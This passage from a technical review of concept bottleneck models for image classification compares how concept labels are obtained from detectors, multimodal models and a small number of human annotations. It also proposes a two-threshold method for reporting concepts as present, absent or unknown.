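Srivastava, Yan and Weng began this line of work in 2024 with VLG-CBM. They used Grounding DINO to search the training images for each concept and trained the concept layer on the results. The detector draws a box around whatever matches the phrase and gives it a confidence score. If the score is above a threshold, the concept is marked present, and a person can check that label by looking inside the box. An absent label means only that nothing scored above the threshold, so there is no box to check.

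To save time, VLG-CBM searches for a concept only in images of the classes to which a language model assigned it. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, showed on CUB how much class information this shortcut leaks into the concept labels. They replaced every concept name with a nonsense phrase such as "bird pizza" and left the rest of the method unchanged. The bottleneck still came close to the accuracy of the ordinary classifier, and one or two nonsense concepts accounted for 95% of the contributions to a class score. If the detector searches for "bird pizza" only in photographs of one species, every positive label belongs to that species, so the concept layer learns to recognise the species.

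When De Santis and colleagues searched for every concept in every image, this advantage disappeared. Accuracy fell sharply, and real concept names did slightly better than nonsense as long as each prediction used few concepts. The search also took more computation, which they estimate at about 300 GPU-days for ImageNet, or roughly 20 seconds per image. The labels were also hard to learn. On test images of birds, the concept layer reproduced the detector's labels with an average AUC of only 0.62, and the worst tenth of the concepts averaged 0.46.

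### A concept nobody queried

The same shortcut raises the question of how to label a concept that nobody has searched for. Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, using their model MM-CBM. It scores concepts for an image and for a text, then compares the two lists of scores, so it can classify images into classes that users name when they run it. The image side learns from OWLv2, another detector that accepts any phrase.

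For each training image, OWLv2 searches only for the concepts listed for that image's class. The full ImageNet list has 4,751 concepts. In repeated runs on CIFAR-100, the class lists averaged about 17 concepts each after filtering. If the ImageNet class lists are similar, each image has about 17 labels based on a search and more than 4,700 that OWLv2 didn't check.

MM-CBM's main version sets all the unchecked labels to zero, the same value as for a concept that OWLv2 looked for and didn't find. With $y_{ik}$ as the label of concept $k$ in image $i$ and $p_{ik}$ as the predicted probability, this "assign-zero" loss is

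$$L_{\text{zero}}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[y_{ik}\log p_{ik}+(1-y_{ik})\log(1-p_{ik})\big].$$

The alternative is masked supervision, which leaves the unchecked pairs out. If $\Omega$ is the set of image-concept pairs that someone or something has checked, the loss becomes

$$L_{\text{mask}}=-\frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(i,k)\in\Omega}\big[y_{ik}\log p_{ik}+(1-y_{ik})\log(1-p_{ik})\big].$$

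Suppose "a beak" is on the list for woodpeckers but not for warblers, and a warbler's beak is plainly visible. The concept layer gives "a beak" a probability of 0.9. Under the assign-zero loss, the label is 0, so training pushes the probability down. With the masked loss, the pair has no effect on training.

More generally, the assign-zero loss is lowest when the prediction equals the probability that the concept is on the class's list multiplied by the probability that OWLv2 would detect it. A layer that can tell species apart will therefore learn to score "a beak" high for woodpeckers and low for warblers. A low score then partly indicates that the image resembles a class without "a beak" on its list. The zeros in the knee X-ray data were similarly ambiguous.

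Shi and colleagues trained both versions on ImageNet with the same concepts and settings. Accuracy was similar, at 81.91% with assigned zeros and 81.44% with masking, but masking left an average of 106 more unqueried concepts per image with an activation above 0.5.

They also removed the scores of all unqueried concepts and classified the images again. Accuracy rose to 86.46% in the assign-zero version and fell to 80.86% in the masked one, where 30.63% of the predictions changed. The 86.46% isn't attainable in practice, because choosing which scores to remove requires knowing the true class. The results show that two bottlenecks with nearly equal accuracy can treat unqueried concepts very differently.

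A human audit of 151 images and 453 concept-image pairs partly tested whether the extra concepts were really in the pictures. People judged 90.7% of the audited OWLv2 detections to be correct. Among sampled concepts that had a high activation but were outside the queried set, they judged 72.9% to be present, so assigning a zero to those present concepts would have been wrong.

The 72.9% applies only to unqueried concepts with high activations, because those are the ones the audit sampled. Most of the thousands of concepts on the list are surely absent from any one image, so the zeros are usually correct, but they are often wrong for concepts with high activations. The remaining 27.1% are evidence that a high activation doesn't establish presence either.

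Shi and colleagues recommend masking when the labels are incomplete, treating unqueried concepts as unknown. This removes false negative labels but doesn't supply true ones. If "a beak" is only on the lists for birds, a masked concept layer is never trained on a teapot labelled "no beak", and nothing in the loss prevents a teapot from scoring high for "a beak". Masking therefore works best when someone also chooses images that are likely to lack the concept and has them checked.

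### Asking a multimodal model

A detector responds mainly to objects, so it can wrongly accept a phrase that names the right objects in the wrong relation. To measure this, Shi and colleagues took 500 COCO photographs with human captions and had GPT-4o write phrases from the captions. Each true phrase got a hard negative with the same objects but a different action or state, such as "dog resting beside a frisbee" for "dog jumping to catch a frisbee". After filtering, 236 pairs remained, and OWLv2 and GPT-4o each judged them against the images.

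| Result on 236 pairs | GPT-4o | OWLv2 |
|---|---|---|
| True phrase accepted | 89.41% | 99.58% |
| Hard negative wrongly accepted | 19.49% | 97.03% |
| True phrase ranked above its hard negative | 82.63% | 53.81% |
| AUC | 0.897 | 0.541 |

Half of the 472 phrases were false, but OWLv2 rejected only 8, and 7 of those rejections were correct. GPT-4o rejected 215, of which 190 were correct. About 88% of each model's rejections were therefore correct, although 8 cases are too few for a reliable estimate. OWLv2's problem on phrases like these is that it almost never answers "absent".

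The comparison favours GPT-4o somewhat, because it also wrote the phrases, though it didn't see the captions when it judged the images. The test is most relevant to concepts that describe an action, a state or a relation between things, and has little bearing on concepts such as "a beak", for which a detector only has to find a part.

De Santis and colleagues use a multimodal model to label an entire bottleneck, which they call M-CBM. They train a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each image with a few active units out of many, on the features of an existing classifier. Each unit is a candidate concept. GPT-4.1 names it after seeing ten images that activate it strongly and ten that don't activate it.

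GPT-4.1 then labels about 1,000 images per concept. Up to 500 activate the unit, and an equal number do not. Half of the inactive images are random and half resemble the active ones. These inactive images provide the negative labels that masking alone lacks. De Santis and colleagues also spread the images across classes, so that a concept doesn't become a label for one class. The labels are 1 for present, 0 for absent and −1 for not annotated, and the masked loss ignores every −1.

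Each request shows GPT-4.1 a grid of 25 images, which keeps the cost of labelling to about $0.14 per concept, or about $370 for the 2,648 ImageNet concepts. The resulting concept layer reproduced GPT-4.1's labels on test images of birds with an average AUC of 0.90, and 0.79 for the worst tenth. De Santis and colleagues point out that this shows the concepts are learnable and consistent but doesn't show that the labels are correct.

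One test compared GPT-4.1 with CUB's human labels on 293 attributes, using 25 random photographs for each. GPT-4.1 agreed with 65.91% of the labels when given only the attribute's name and 69.46% when it also saw example images. Showing it one photograph at a time raised agreement to 74.00%, but would have increased the cost for ImageNet to $9,250.

These figures don't separate missed features from invented ones. Most CUB attributes are absent from any given photograph. If a fifth of the labels in this test were positive, always answering "absent" would have matched 80% of them. In at least a third of the disagreements in the 69.46% run, GPT-4.1 would then have reported a feature that the worker had marked as absent. Noise in CUB's labels accounts for some of these disagreements, and newer models may do better.

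M-CBM still prints "NOT concept" when a concept's value is negative. Its concept layer outputs a logit, which is negative when the predicted probability is below one half, so "NOT" could mean "probably absent" if the display uses the raw logits. De Santis and colleagues standardise the logits before the final layer, however, and if the display uses the standardised values, "NOT" again means below average, even though the bottleneck learned from real decisions about whether concepts were present.

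### Questions that contain "not"

Multimodal models can also misread negation. *Skeleton-and-Strategy Prompting* (Cai, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) tests several of them on NegVQA, a benchmark of negated questions such as "What is not in front of the door?". The questions appear to offer two answers, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time. The method reduces a question to its structure, such as "Which X is not Y?", and has the model write a one-sentence strategy for questions of that type. The structure and strategy are then added to the prompt, and the model is not retrained.

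| Model | Plain negated question | With structure and strategy |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 65.1% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3VL-8B | 70.6% | 75.5% |
| LLaVA-OneVision2-8B | 73.2% | 76.3% |
| InternVL3-2B | 61.2% | 67.8% |
| Qwen3VL-2B | 51.0% | 54.4% |

On a second set of questions, which express absence without using the words "no", "not" or "without", GPT-4o answered 56.58% correctly when asked plainly and 64.24% with the method. Using a larger model therefore does not guarantee that an indirect question about absence will work.

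Much of the improvement may come from a general hint to pick the opposite answer. The three larger open models averaged 69.6% with the plain question, 74.2% when Cai and colleagues chose the structure and strategy at random, and 77.0% with the full method. Some of the strategies are instructions to choose the option that is incorrect for the picture. This helps when one of two options must be wrong, but it doesn't help decide whether a beak is visible.

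A bottleneck can avoid making the model interpret negation by asking an affirmative question, such as "Is a rosy breast visible?", and treating "no" as the negative label. But "no" is ambiguous, because it is also correct when a tree trunk hides the bird's breast. It is safer to ask whether the breast is visible and, only if it is, whether it is rosy.

### A few hundred human labels

Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts Worth Having*, keep people in the process but ask for far fewer labels than an ordinary bottleneck needs. Their method, VH-CBM, takes image vectors from CLIP or from DINO, a model trained on images alone. A Gaussian process for each concept then spreads the human labels to similar images. How strongly two images with vectors $z$ and $z'$ influence each other depends on the distance between them:

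$$K(z,z')=\alpha^2\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert z-z'\rVert^2}{2\rho^2}\right).$$

The method learns the overall scale $\alpha$ and the length $\rho$, which sets how quickly the influence fades. It needs no text vector for the concept. A linear layer predicts the class from the concept scores.

The tests began with human labels for 40 images, then added five rounds of labelling, each equivalent to 60 fully labelled images. The total is equivalent to 340 images, or 7% of the training set for CUB and 1.4% for CelebA. The table compares the CLIP version with two bottlenecks that use no human concept labels. Derma is a set of skin photographs whose concepts are seven types of lesion.

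| Dataset | AUC: Label-free CBM | AUC: VLG-CBM | AUC: VH-CBM | Calibration error: Label-free CBM | Calibration error: VLG-CBM | Calibration error: VH-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3d | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| CelebA | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.04 |
| Derma | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| CUB | 0.45 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.02 |

The calibration error compares predicted probabilities with outcomes. Debole and colleagues sort the predictions, keep a running total of outcome minus prediction, and divide the gap between the total's highest and lowest values by the number of images. An error near zero means that one can read the predictions as actual probabilities, which isn't possible with a cosine.

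CelebA provides better evidence than CUB because its labels describe individual photographs, while CUB's probably describe whole species again. That may also explain why VLG-CBM reached 0.91 on CUB but no more than 0.68 elsewhere. On CelebA, VH-CBM's AUC of 0.82 is well above Label-free CBM's 0.68 but below the 0.93 of a bottleneck trained on all the labels. Label-free CBM's AUCs on both datasets were much lower in the earlier comparison with human labels, which had some of the same authors.

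The CLIP version's results support the earlier point that image vectors can contain evidence about a concept that comparison with the concept's text vector doesn't reveal. Designers may not need a Gaussian process to use this evidence. With DINO vectors, an ordinary linear classifier trained on the same number of labelled images did as well as the Gaussian process or better on CelebA and Derma. However, the linear classifier's probabilities were much less well calibrated than the Gaussian process's on CelebA and CUB with CLIP vectors.

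VH-CBM can also select which image-concept pairs people should label, choosing those with the highest model uncertainty in each round. Compared with random selection, this raised the concept F1 score by 0.01 to 0.03 with CLIP vectors. With DINO vectors it brought no gain, and on Derma the score was 0.04 lower. Random selection is simpler and seems good enough.

The Gaussian process's uncertainty is high when few labelled images resemble the new one, so it can be low even when a concept's status is unknown. A woodpecker with its breast behind the trunk may resemble many labelled images, and if people marked the breast in those as "not rosy", the method will confidently predict the same. However, VH-CBM accepts concepts with more than two values, such as colours, so a designer could give one concept the values "present", "absent" and "not visible". The model would then predict a separate probability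 that the part is hidden, though Debole and colleagues didn't test this.

### Cost, errors and room for "unknown"

The table applies these methods to the 211 bird concepts in Label-free CBM. The GPT-4.1 cost assumes 1,000 images per concept, and the human cost assumes 340 images and three seconds per judgement. The error rates come from the relational phrases and may be quite different for a bird's beak or breast.

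| Source of the decision | Cost | Present, called absent | Absent, called present | How to allow "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | GPU time | 0.4% (OWLv2) | 97.0% (OWLv2) | Leave a gap between two confidence thresholds |
| Multimodal model, 25 images per request | About $30 | 10.6% (GPT-4o) | 19.5% (GPT-4o) | Ask about visibility first |
| Multimodal model, one image per request | About $740 | No separate figure | No separate figure | Ask about visibility first |
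| People | About 60 hours | No separate figure | No separate figure | Add "not visible" as an answer |

None of the three methods includes "unknown" as a tested output. In M-CBM, the training label −1 means that a question was not asked, and the finished bottleneck still gives every concept a value in every image.

People's time is the main resource these methods require. A designer can reduce the time needed by having people label the concepts that explanations most often show as absent, and using a detector or a multimodal model for the others. If the designer uses such a model to claim absence, a person should still check a sample of its "no" answers.

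### Two thresholds for one concept

No published test covers the following procedure, which combines the within-class comparison with the option of an "unknown" answer. It works with any concept score $s$, including CLIP's, and replaces the single cut-off with two:

$$\text{report}(s)=\begin{cases}\text{absent} & \text{if } s\le t_{\text{low}},\\ \text{unknown} & \text{if } t_{\text{low}}<s<t_{\text{high}},\\ \text{present} & \text{if } s\ge t_{\text{high}}.\end{cases}$$

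Adult male downy woodpeckers, for example, have a red patch on the back of the head and adult females don't, so the concept can be truly present or absent within one species. The male's patch can also be hidden when the bird faces the camera.

1. Collect about 60 photographs of downy woodpeckers that the bottleneck didn't train on. A person marks the patch in each as present, absent or not visible, without seeing the scores.
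2. Sort the photographs by score. Set $t_{\text{low}}$ as high as possible while at least 90% of the photographs at or below it are marked absent. Photographs marked "not visible" count as errors here.
3. Set $t_{\text{high}}$ as low as possible while at least 90% of the photographs at or above it are marked present.
4. Check $t_{\text{low}}$ on new photographs. A person only needs to look at those that score below it.

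Suppose the first three steps give this result:

| Score | Patch present | Patch absent | Not visible | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At or below $t_{\text{low}}$ | 0 | 12 | 1 | Absent |
| Between the thresholds | 9 | 11 | 11 | Unknown |
| At or above $t_{\text{high}}$ | 15 | 1 | 0 | Present |

"Absent" is right for 12 of 13 photographs (92%), and about half of all the photographs get "unknown". With only 13 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 67% to 99%. It is probably below 92%, because the threshold was chosen to suit these photographs. This is why the fourth step matters. If 29 new low-scoring photographs all plainly lack the patch, one can be 95% confident that fewer than one in ten claims of absence is wrong, since $0.9^{29}\approx 0.047$. If there is one exception, the same confidence requires 46 low-scoring photographs. In this example, a little over a fifth of the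 photographs score low, so finding 29 takes about 130 new photographs.

The procedure is useful even when it fails to find a threshold. If eight of the twelve hidden patches had scored below $t_{\text{low}}$, "absent" would be right for only 12 of 20 photographs. If no lower threshold reached 90%, the score couldn't be used to tell a missing patch from a hidden one. The designer could then add a separate check of whether the back of the head is visible, and use the thresholds only when it is. Scores as weak as those in the within-class tests, even after CHILI, may have no usable threshold.

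As with a single cut-off, the predictive value of a low score will fall if males are much more common in use than in the sample. A threshold for downy woodpeckers may also not suit another species, and the threshold can't be chosen by species because the species is what the bottleneck has to predict. The designer should repeat the test for the species most easily confused with downy woodpeckers and use the lowest $t_{\text{low}}$ for all of them.

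### What to print in place of "NOT"

MM-CBM sets every negative concept value to zero. One reason, according to Shi and colleagues, is that a negative value might mean either the negation of a concept or its complete absence. A missing feature can then never count as evidence for a class, as with the learned switch described earlier.

A bottleneck with standardised activations can keep that evidence and change only the wording of its explanations, so its predictions stay the same. If a concept has passed the two-threshold test, the explanation can print "present", "absent" or "unknown". For all other concepts, it should print "below average" where it now prints "NOT".

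"A rosy breast" can't pass the test among red-headed woodpeckers because none of them has one, so there are no photographs with the concept to compare. With the earlier example values, a weight of −0.4 and an activation of −0.5, the entry would read "a rosy breast: below average, +0.2 for Red headed Woodpecker". If a person or a tested detector has confirmed that the breast is visible and white, the entry can be marked "absent", with that check given as the reason.
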